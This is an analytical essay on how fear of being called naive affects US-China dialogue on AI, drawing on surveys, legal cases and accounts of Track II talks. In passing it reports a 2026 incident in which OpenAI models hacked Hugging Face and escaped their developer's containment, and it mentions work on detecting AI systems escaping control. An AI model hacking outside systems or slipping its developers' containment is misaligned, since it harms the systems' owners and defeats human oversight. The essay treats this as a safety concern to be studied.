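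Ambition to serve in government seems to matter at least as much as age. Several interviewees said that people with this ambition chose their words carefully, while those who had given it up spoke more freely. Some thought their opinions or earlier work on China had already ruled them out. Someone who engages China may therefore worry less about a hostile newspaper column itself than about whether it will later keep them from being hired by the government.

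Chinese Americans described a harsher version of the charge. Many said people questioned their loyalty, and one said it was "open season" on anyone of Chinese descent "to the left of Gordon Chang", the Gatestone Institute commentator. Another interviewee had received death threats over their views on China policy. Cerny and Truex write in a summary of the study that many Asian American interviewees felt others undervalued their knowledge of China or treated it as compromising.

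Suspicion can undermine the aim of avoiding deception if it drives away Americans who read Chinese and know the country's institutions. The Americans who remain will be easier to deceive because they are less likely to notice that a host has links to an intelligence agency, or that a colleague's supposedly private opinion repeats a recent editorial.

### Mirroring, silence and leaving

Few interviewees said they lied about their opinions. More often they framed their advice in the prevailing language of threat so that people would listen, which Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring. For example, an engager who wanted a hotline for AI accidents might begin by saying that China steals American technology, then present the hotline as a way to learn more about Chinese systems.

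Mirroring need not be dishonest. One interviewee sometimes felt a need to begin by calling China a challenge, but also believed that it was one. Another said that officials would dismiss anyone who dismissed their concerns. A third compared mirroring to marriage, in which it helps to acknowledge what your spouse has said before you disagree. Bessent mentioned America's lead whenever he discussed the AI talks, which looks similar, though he may have done so simply because he believed it.

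Several people said that they or their organisations also avoided the word "engagement", especially with members of Congress, and one respondent thought that using "cooperation" marked a person as marginal. The hawks Cerny and Truex interviewed did not report having to soften their language.

If many people mirror one another, each may come to think the others are more hawkish than they are. One interviewee guessed that colleagues who were really a five on a ten-point scale from dove to hawk talked like a seven. The private answers were milder than Washington's public debate. In the anonymous group, 90 per cent of respondents agreed that Washington should cooperate with Beijing on issues of shared concern, or 78 per cent after Cerny and Truex adjusted for the shortage of Republicans and other imbalances. The question did not mention AI, and some who said yes may have been thinking of climate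 change or disease. Even so, most specialists can accept an idea in private and still hesitate to raise it in public.

Self-censorship is a simpler response. The respondent who complained about "Beijing's pocket" spoke less often "in order to not provoke false attacks on my patriotism". Direct censorship by employers seems unusual. One person's superiors wanted a paper to portray China as more threatening than its writer believed it was, but the writer refused. Another's boss censored an article for criticising current China policy. Most participants seemed comfortable speaking openly at work, partly because people tend to choose employers who share their views.

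A few interviewees wanted to leave the field altogether. The study does not measure how many others had already left, because Cerny and Truex surveyed people who still worked in it. Such departures could lead a survey to understate how common pressure is. Suppose 100 people enter a profession, 40 of them come under pressure, and 20 of those leave. A survey of the remaining 80 would find 20 who had felt pressure, or 25 per cent, when the true figure was 40 per cent.

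Specialists can also face pressure to take a softer line on China. Some respondents had been told to soften their criticism of the country, and one thought people in global development were expected to support cooperation on health and climate. Hawks recalled being outsiders when Washington was enthusiastic about free trade. Specialists in any period probably find it easier to agree with the people who fund and hire them.

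### An earlier survey

Complaints of this kind predate the current alarm about AI. In December 2020 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations surveyed 125 American organisations that work on China and security. Berris, Costigan and colleagues (2021), in *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China*, report that 82 replied, a much higher response rate than Cerny and Truex had. Of the 82, 26 said that increasingly polarised American policy and rhetoric on China had directly harmed their work. One respondent complained that many legislators attributed any attempt at complexity to "a soft hand or a soft head". Another said that China scholars were afraid their publications might get them into trouble in the United States.

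The committee runs dialogues with China itself, so it has an interest in the subject, and it acknowledges a bias towards established organisations. But it also asked about other obstacles, several of which came from Beijing. Thirteen organisations said that fears for personal safety discouraged travel to China, often because Beijing had detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, in 2018. Seventeen reported trouble getting visas or permission to visit. Respondents from universities, think tanks and nonprofits all said that they could not hold effective Track II dialogues inside China because of its political climate. An American who turns down a meeting in Beijing may therefore be much more afraid of being detained there than of being criticised in Washington.

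The survey's evidence on funding is mixed. Half the organisations said their budgets had grown over the previous three to five years, and only 12 said theirs had shrunk. Yet respondents worried that very few foundations supported work without an agenda of their own, and one was concerned that government funding favoured "negative exposé reports". An interviewee told Cerny and Truex that funders want to know whether a scholar can influence policy, which depends on good relations with policymakers. A reputation for naivety could therefore cost someone a grant even if the funder thought it undeserved.

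### Is the agreement real?

Some people reject the idea that Washington suffers from groupthink about China. Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute told The Wire China in January 2025 that there was "a consensus of concern" about where China was heading, but clearly no consensus about what to do. He pointed out that Washington had argued for four years over American investment in China and failed to pass a bill restricting business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies.

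On this view, specialists became more hawkish because Beijing behaved worse, for example in its repression in Hong Kong and Xinjiang and its conduct in the South China Sea. Cerny and Truex accept that most participants based their unfavourable opinions of the Chinese government on specific things it had done. Their experiment also gives this view some support. If fear were the main reason for tough talk, giving a name should have changed people's answers much more than it did.

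Dissenters are also easy to find. Interviewees named Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, and Ryan Hass of Brookings as influential figures who push back against the dominant view. Hass takes part in the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua on AI, so engaging with China has not silenced him. But he is an established expert who runs a research centre. One interviewee called people like him "bold" and said that anyone less clever would be "laughed out of the room". A 28-year-old might not get the same hearing.

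Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, tested whether there is a consensus. In December 2022 they asked 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public to rate, from 0 to 6, how much American interests were threatened by the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. Policymakers from the George W. Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations rated the threat about a point higher than academics, think-tank researchers or the public did. Republicans rated it higher than Democrats in every group, and by more than a point among the policymakers.

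Lin and Ralston conclude that people have overstated the consensus. They did not ask about pressure, but their results are compatible with it, since people can disagree in a survey and still be careful what they say at work. The gap between policymakers and everyone else may help explain mirroring, because a think-tank researcher who wants to influence officials, or to become one, is addressing people more alarmed than the researcher's own colleagues.

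Lin and Ralston also found that experts on East Asia felt less threatened than other experts, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. An engager might say that knowledge reduces needless fear, while a critic might say that people who study a country closely grow too sympathetic to it. Lin and Ralston warn that regional specialists can focus too much on detail and miss the larger strategic picture. The survey cannot settle which view is right, because it measured how threatened people felt, not whether their judgments were correct.

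The three surveys measured different things, so nobody should read their percentages as a trend.

| | Berris and colleagues | Lin and Ralston | Cerny and Truex |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they asked | December 2020 | December 2022 | August to October 2023 |
| Who answered | 82 organisations | 1,270 experts and 1,931 members of the public | 495 people at think tanks and similar organisations |
| What they asked about | Obstacles to work on China | Belt and Road as a threat | Views on China and social pressure |
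| Most relevant result | 26 said polarised US policy and rhetoric harmed their work | Policymakers felt the most threatened | 108 reported pressure on themselves or colleagues |

The climate has also changed since 2023. Some of Cerny and Truex's interviewees thought groupthink had peaked in 2022 or early 2023. By 2026 a Republican president was holding AI talks with Beijing, which may have made the subject safer to discuss. But by then members of Congress were asking the Justice Department to look into foreign influence on the American AI debate.

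Chinese colleagues also told Truex that a similar study in China would find the same thing "but on steroids". They thought it would be impossible to carry out there because people would be too afraid to answer.

### The Tellis case

A criminal case is a more serious worry than a rude column. The FBI arrested Ashley Tellis, a specialist in Indo-Pacific security who advised the State Department, on 11 October 2025. Prosecutors charged him with unlawful retention of national defence information, according to the Justice Department's *Government Employee Arrested for Unlawful Retention of National Defense Information*. They did not charge him with spying for China or acting as its agent.

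Investigators said in an affidavit that they had found more than 1,000 pages marked secret or top secret at Tellis's home in Virginia, and alleged that he had met Chinese officials at a restaurant, as Bloomberg Law's *Former White House India Adviser Charged Under Espionage Act* (2025) reported. According to ClearanceJobs, a trade publication for people with security clearances, he arrived at one dinner with an envelope and left without it. The conversations described in the complaint touched on AI and other subjects. Tellis's lawyers pointed out that the government had not accused him of passing classified information to anyone.

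Tellis denied the charges, according to Particle.news' *Ashley Tellis Denies Charges After Virginia Arrest Over Classified Documents*. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted him on 11 counts of wilful retention. On 16 April a judge dismissed the case, IANS (2026) reported. Prosecutors had charged him under a section of the Espionage Act that covers people in "unauthorised possession" of secrets. His lawyers argued that it could not apply to him because he held a clearance and the government had entrusted him with the documents. The judge did not decide whether Tellis had done what prosecutors alleged, and the dismissal left them free to charge him again, according to India West.

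The Tellis case is not proof that talking to Chinese officials is a crime, or that Tellis was passing secrets to Beijing. It could still make people nervous about such meetings. A scholar with a clearance might reasonably conclude that an ordinary dinner with a Chinese diplomat would look sinister if the government later investigated the scholar over something else. IANS noted that the case drew attention in Washington's national security circles, but that doesn't show that anyone cancelled a meeting.

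A case involving South Korea, an American ally, comes closer to what an engager might do. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, for failing to register as a South Korean agent under FARA. In October 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop the case after a year if she complied with restrictions on her travel and contacts, according to The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026). Terry maintained her innocence but acknowledged accepting gifts and sharing with South Korean intelligence officers notes for a meeting between State Department officials and outside experts.

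Experts at unofficial dialogues often talk to both officials at home and foreigners abroad, and they are useful partly because they pass ideas between the two. Terry's case suggests that they should be very careful about which notes they share. It gives them little reason to avoid conferences, since it also involved gifts and intelligence officers.

### What is known about AI talks

None of the three surveys asked about talks on AI, and the people who join such talks are in different positions. A computer scientist with a permanent university job and no wish to work in government has little to lose from being called naive, while a former official who hopes to return to the Pentagon has much more. Someone at an AI company may need the employer's permission, and the company may have defence contracts to protect. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China, told The Wire China that groupthink was spreading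 from Washington to the technology industry through companies such as Palantir and Anduril, which both sell to the American military. If he is right, some AI researchers could face the same pressure as think-tank staff even if they have no dealings with Congress.

Some incidents that might suggest deterrence have other possible explanations. Google DeepMind did not join OpenAI and Anthropic staff at the 2023 Geneva meetings. It might have feared criticism or thought the meetings a poor use of time. The companies that attended kept the talks confidential, but so do the organisers of most Track II dialogues. After the attacks on his April 2026 panel, Sanders announced no speakers from Chinese institutions for his Senate briefing in September. He may have wanted to avoid more attacks, or he may have thought senators from both parties would listen more readily to a Nobel laureate.

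The charge has not stopped unofficial talks. The main dialogues, including the one between Brookings and Tsinghua and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, have continued. But this does not show that everyone invited agreed to take part, because organisers can usually replace an expert who declines.

If the pattern in Cerny and Truex's interviews holds for AI, the Americans most likely to decline to take part are those early in their careers, those who want government jobs, and those whose Chinese background already attracts suspicion. Delegations would then rely more on older experts with secure reputations. They would lose some of the people who might run American AI policy in ten years, and who would benefit most from knowing their Chinese counterparts.

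### A survey that would answer the question

A better survey would start with everyone invited to a US-China dialogue on AI since 2023, including those who declined. There are probably no more than a few hundred of them. The dialogues' organisers could forward the questions so that the researchers never saw a list of names.

Before asking how people felt, the survey should ask whether they have turned down an invitation, attended on condition that nobody published their name, or left a meeting off their CV. Those who declined should then choose their main reasons from a list that includes lack of time, an employer's rules, worries about a clearance, fear of detention in China, doubts that the talks were useful, and fear of public criticism. If the list left out the other reasons, researchers would be likely to blame the charge of naivety for refusals that had nothing to do with it.

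Too few people are invited for a comparison of acceptance rates before and after the attacks on Sanders to be reliable. If, for example, 30 of 40 people accepted invitations before April 2026 and 24 of 40 accepted afterwards, the rate would have fallen from 75 to 60 per cent. The margin of error on that difference would be about 20 percentage points either way, so the fall could easily be chance.

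An experiment with hypothetical invitations would yield more data from the same people. Each person would read six invitations and say how likely they were to accept each one. The researchers would randomly vary the location, whether the organisers planned to publish names, whether the employer approved, and whether a member of Congress had recently called earlier participants naive. With 150 people, this would produce 900 answers, and the researchers could compare each person's answers with one another. The results would show roughly how much an accusation matters compared with a trip to Beijing or an employer's disapproval, though people may say they would accept invitations that they would decline in practice.

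Researchers should also ask organisers whom they considered but did not invite. Some organisers may have left out a junior scholar to protect the scholar's career, or a Chinese American expert because they expected trouble from Congress. Those people would not appear in any count of refusals.

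## How do engagers answer the charge and protect themselves?

Engagers usually answer the charge of naivety by arguing that the United States gains from talking to a government it distrusts, because Americans learn what the Chinese fear, what they can do and where they are weak. They seldom argue that Beijing can be trusted. They also take precautions, some to avoid being deceived and others to avoid appearing deceived, though all of these have drawbacks.

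### What talking reveals

Jeannette Chu has made the argument especially bluntly. She was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, so she knows the kind of restrictions Beijing wants lifted. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, she said talks give Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. According to Chow, she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

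This does not sound like appeasement. Others who see China mainly as a competitor also want more unofficial talks. *China and Deep Bench Diplomatic Power*, published by the US Air Force's university, recommends expanding Track II networks to compete with Beijing. But Chu's remark may also confirm some Chinese experts' suspicion that safety talks are a cover for gathering intelligence. She gives no example in her quoted remarks of anything Washington has learned from such talks. A convincing example would be something Americans could not have learned from Chinese research papers, testing open-weight models or spying.

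R. David Edelman, who was the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, looked back on seven years of Brookings's dialogue with Tsinghua in a July 2026 Brookings podcast. He said Chinese participants are among those who worry that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons. He also thought it significant to hear from Beijing that even the Chinese government could not keep up with the pace of technology.

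Neither point was a secret by then. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had publicly urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference that February, as the newsletter aisafetychina noted. Edelman might reply that a worry is more believable when several people tell him about it over several years, with no audience to impress. That would be reasonable, but outsiders can't check it.

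The best example concerns general military talks, not AI. Sarah Beran was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council when Beijing cut off military talks in 2022. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she recalls that the administration used unofficial (Track II) meetings to float ideas about who might take part in new talks and what they would discuss. It then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to restart the talks. Anyone can check that outcome, and Beran was well placed to know what the unofficial meetings had contributed.

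The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have also used war games to learn about each other. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the games, explains that the two teams took turns writing scenarios, such as an accident with an AI-enabled weapon. Each team's choice of dangers revealed what worried it most, though she does not say which team had which worries.

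Before the first few meetings, the teams exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos were among the most useful things they did. If American officers believe that China does not understand the dangers, they may conclude that caution at home is pointless and rush their own systems into service. Chinese officers may reason the same way. A memo showing that the other side understands the dangers weakens this reasoning, although it does not show that the other side's army will act on what its scholars know.

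An anonymous former senior US official gave a more alarming example in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). During a discussion of acceptable error rates for military AI, a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was really acceptable, he asked whether the result would be "one dead American". The former US official was not sure how to take the remark. The Chinese official may have been joking, but if he was serious, the Americans had learned something important about at least one official.

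Experts had expected the Geneva talks to offer a glimpse of Beijing's thinking about AI, according to AP News. Americans learned even from those talks that the Chinese delegation cared more about chips than about runaway AI.

Nearly all these examples concern attitudes, so they support the claim that talks reveal what Chinese participants fear. They offer much less support for Chu's claim that talks reveal capabilities and vulnerabilities. Engagers may have better examples that they cannot publish.

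Some doubt that visitors reliably learn even about attitudes in China. In *What the Engagement Debate Misses*, Li (2026), a Chinese researcher who has seen these visits from both sides, writes that scholars at prominent Chinese think tanks deliver briefings that closely follow the official line, and that hosts show visitors a small and polished part of the country. Li once toured a data industry park outside Shanghai where the delegation found an empty exhibition hall and a single employee. Li does not call the visitors naive or want the exchanges to stop, but warns that a visitor may bring home a mistaken impression with "the authority of firsthand experience", which makes it harder for others to challenge.

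The objection applies much more to tours and briefings than to war games, because a delegate cannot prepare an answer for every turn of an unfamiliar crisis. Li's remedies include making more use of Chinese people living abroad, who know how the system works and can speak more freely. Suspicion of Chinese Americans in Washington makes that harder.

### What China learns in return

The former official who told DefenseScoop about the safety level assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, adding that a report through Chinese intelligence would get there faster.

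That is a good answer when the information is a warning. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed opening the September 2026 talks with a technical briefing on a July incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It quoted Helen Toner's view that honestly showing China what Americans are observing is "a huge way to influence" it. Chinese officials would also learn from such a briefing how an American company failed to contain its own models. Washington might well accept that if the briefing made Chinese companies more careful.

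Giving away methods would be a bad way for the Americans to answer the charge of naivety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wants the two countries to discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. But he would not let either side explain the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from a model, or share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He wants Washington to work out the limits with AI companies, which know what is sensitive but have their own interests.

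Explaining official American policy gives away little because much of it is public. Schneider pointed out that the United States had published policies on military AI while her colleagues were still waiting for Chinese equivalents. A war game is riskier because a retired general's moves may show how Washington would really respond to an accident, though Chinese players reveal their instincts too.

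Eavesdropping is another risk, and Americans have benefited from it themselves. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, American codebreakers read Tokyo's secret instructions to its delegates and learned how small a fleet Japan would accept. A delegation with a private fallback position on AI should assume that Beijing will try to discover it.

### Sending people who look tough

Washington has usually assigned these talks to people who are hard to portray as soft on China. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American team in Geneva, had helped design the chip controls that the Chinese complained about. In a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Bessent said that the Chinese were "trailing substantially" and that Washington wanted to keep its lead.

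Unofficial delegations often do the same with former soldiers and security officials. In November 2023 half a dozen retired American officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing, according to The Wire China (2024). The Americans included a former NATO supreme commander and a former director of the National Security Agency.

A smaller group went to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to talk about losing control of AI. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, went with Mark Beall, the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Karson Elmgren, a researcher. Kelly presented a method, based on intelligence practice, for spotting early signs that an AI system is escaping control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026) argues that common cause on such risks "is not a concession", and that if Americans stay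 away, others will set the rules without them.

They left Beijing the day before Bernie Sanders held his panel on much the same danger. A critic would find it harder to call a retired FBI agent a useful idiot than to call a socialist senator one, even when their arguments overlap. But having a tough envoy probably matters less than which president sends him. The Atlantic's *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't* argues that Republican hawks kept largely quiet about Trump's conciliatory steps towards Beijing in May 2026, and would have been "unsparing" if a Democrat had taken them.

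The precautions engagers take usually leave the talks short of technical expertise. According to China-US Focus, a website that a Hong Kong foundation publishes, most participants in recent Track II talks on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. The official talks have a similar problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objected that the Treasury had "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander suggest pairing senior officials with technical experts, which would help only if Beijing did the same.

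Tough language may also make Beijing less willing to listen, though this is harder to show. When Bessent said on 8 September that America could not pause AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", he gave Beijing little reason to offer restraint. Before the talks that month, China's state broadcaster published a post attacking Anthropic and demanding that Washington prove its rules applied to American companies first. Beijing still sent negotiators to New York and accepted the incident channel. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thinks American sanctions have made her dialogue more difficult, and says less about American rhetoric. Opening with a hard line, as in discourse mirroring, may therefore harm a dialogue less than new American restrictions announced just before a meeting.

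### Keeping export controls off the agenda

If the two sides do not discuss export controls, the American delegation cannot trade them for safety promises. In Geneva in 2024, American officials refused to negotiate over the controls, but the Chinese delegation complained about them anyway. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the New York talks in 2026 had excluded the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American models. That would leave cyberattacks, the use of AI to make weapons, and technical failures to discuss.

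The obvious disadvantage is that this leaves out much of what Beijing cares about. NPR reports that American officials tend to worry about cyberattacks and loss of control, while Chinese officials think more about the stability of their regime and making their own hardware. In its post, the Chinese broadcaster asked for "a distinction between what constitutes a genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. Chip controls would test that distinction, because Washington describes them as a security measure and Beijing thinks they are meant to hold China back.

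A narrow agenda can exclude a danger that the talks should address. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 were particularly concerned about open-weight models. Talks that excluded policy on these models could cover how criminals misuse AI, but not whether companies should release a dangerous model to everyone. The Center for American Progress notes that some experts heard a hint of possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in a recent speech by Xi. If Beijing is becoming willing to discuss the subject, excluding it may waste an opportunity.

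Ryan Hass of Brookings called Biden's Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. He wants diplomats to agree on the agenda beforehand. The Americans could let the Chinese state their complaint about chips at the start, for a fixed time and without negotiation. They would concede nothing by listening, although a critic might still report that export controls had been "on the table".

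### Briefing Washington and naming funders

The Americans who went to Thailand in May 2024 met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices beforehand, and planned to meet them again afterwards. The Pentagon and the White House had asked the retired officers who went to Beijing in November 2023 to sound out the Chinese a week before Biden met Xi. An engager who can point to official contacts like these can much more credibly deny working behind the government's back.

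However, briefings make unofficial talks less unofficial. A Chinese participant may wonder whether a retired general is offering his own idea or testing one for the Pentagon, and choose his words accordingly. Briefings also weaken the "total deniability" that Edelman values, since a government that helped plan a conversation cannot easily disown it. And they require interested officials. Scott Kennedy, who runs unofficial economic talks at the think tank CSIS, told NPR that such talks need some government support on both sides and cannot fill a "vacuum" of leadership.

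Disclosing funders protects engagers against a different accusation, that they take money from Beijing. Brookings named its funder, Minderoo Foundation founder Andrew Forrest, who opened a public event about the dialogue in January 2025. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, reminded the audience that Brookings was committed to its independence.

Disclosing a donor gives critics material. A critic could suggest that Forrest, an Australian billionaire, wants good relations with China for commercial reasons, because his mining company, Fortescue, sells most of its iron ore there. But the critic would have no hidden payment to expose, and others could weigh the suggestion against what the dialogue has published. A donor who speaks publicly can also exaggerate what the dialogue achieved. Forrest seemed to credit the teams' glossary of AI terms with the presidents' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons,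 which was more than the scholars claimed.

### Where to meet and what to publish

Meeting in a third country, as in the Thailand meeting and the Brookings rounds held beside the Munich Security Conference, avoids both Chinese visas and guided tours. But Americans who never go to China miss a lot. Kelly and colleagues had some of their most substantive conversations in hallways, over meals and in side meetings with Chinese researchers, officials and industry representatives, many of whom would not have been in Munich. Xiao says that more than 20 Chinese experts have contributed to her dialogue but cannot always attend, and distant venues are unlikely to make that easier.

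Confidentiality is the most useful protection, but it also has the greatest drawbacks. Meserole says the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing for the first few years, which eased pressure on the talks and helped build trust. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who joined several unofficial AI talks in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. The Americans who went to Thailand asked DefenseScoop to delay its article until the meeting was over.

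Secrecy also gives critics a reason for suspicion. In *The Dangerous Delusion of Quiet Diplomacy with China*, Yu attacks half a century of advice to deal with Beijing behind closed doors, and says few doctrines have produced "so much credulity with so little to show for it". He is writing about diplomacy in general, but secrecy is a particular problem for engagers on AI. Their main defence is that they learn things, but they have promised not to repeat much of what they learn, so sceptics have to take their word for it.

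Organisers can reduce the suspicion without exposing anyone's remarks. They can publish names and an agreed text, as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations did in October 2025, though being named might deter a junior scholar who fears for a government career from taking part. Organisers could also archive a full record and open it after ten or fifteen years. Historians could then check what each side had learned, as they have begun to do with Pugwash, but participants would have to trust that nobody would leak the record sooner.

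### Talk, but sign nothing

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before the May 2026 summit, welcomed talks with Beijing but warned against any formal agreement. It used two treaties to show how an agreement can hurt the country that complies with it.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, while the others had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks an AI treaty could fail in either way, because inspectors can measure a battleship but cannot easily tell permitted AI research from forbidden research.

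The naval example is weaker than it looks. The treaty allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States, so while it lasted it restrained Japan more. The biological example is stronger, although President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 for America's own reasons, so the treaty required Washington to give up little more.

The Soviet case also suggests a risk for the AI incident channel that R Street does not mention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat to avoid exposing the secret programme. A government is least likely to report an AI accident honestly when the accident would reveal a broken promise.

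R Street's model for useful talks is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But the two governments created it by signing a memorandum in 1963. In 1972 they signed an agreement that covered how their warships should behave near one another but did not limit how many each could build. R Street's argument therefore supports narrower advice than its title suggests. Washington should not accept limits on AI that it cannot check, but it could safely sign an agreement on which incidents each side will report, to whom and how quickly.

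The main objection to non-binding talks is that they may change nothing. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* says that recent US-China engagement has "yielded little other than frustration", though it still calls for the two countries to build channels for later. The Center for American Progress proposes steps short of a treaty, including a shared definition of a serious threat, a regular working group and a promise to publish research on keeping AI under control. It argues that publishing such research could benefit America even if China published nothing, because safer Chinese models are less likely to cause a disaster.

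Hass defends patience because, in his experience, several meetings may achieve nothing before one achieves a lot. That may be true, but engagers could use it to excuse any number of useless meetings. They would be more convincing if they said in advance what they expected and by when. For the incident channel, the two governments could aim to agree on a definition of an incident within six months. They could then hold an unannounced drill in which one side reports an imaginary accident and both record how long the reply takes.
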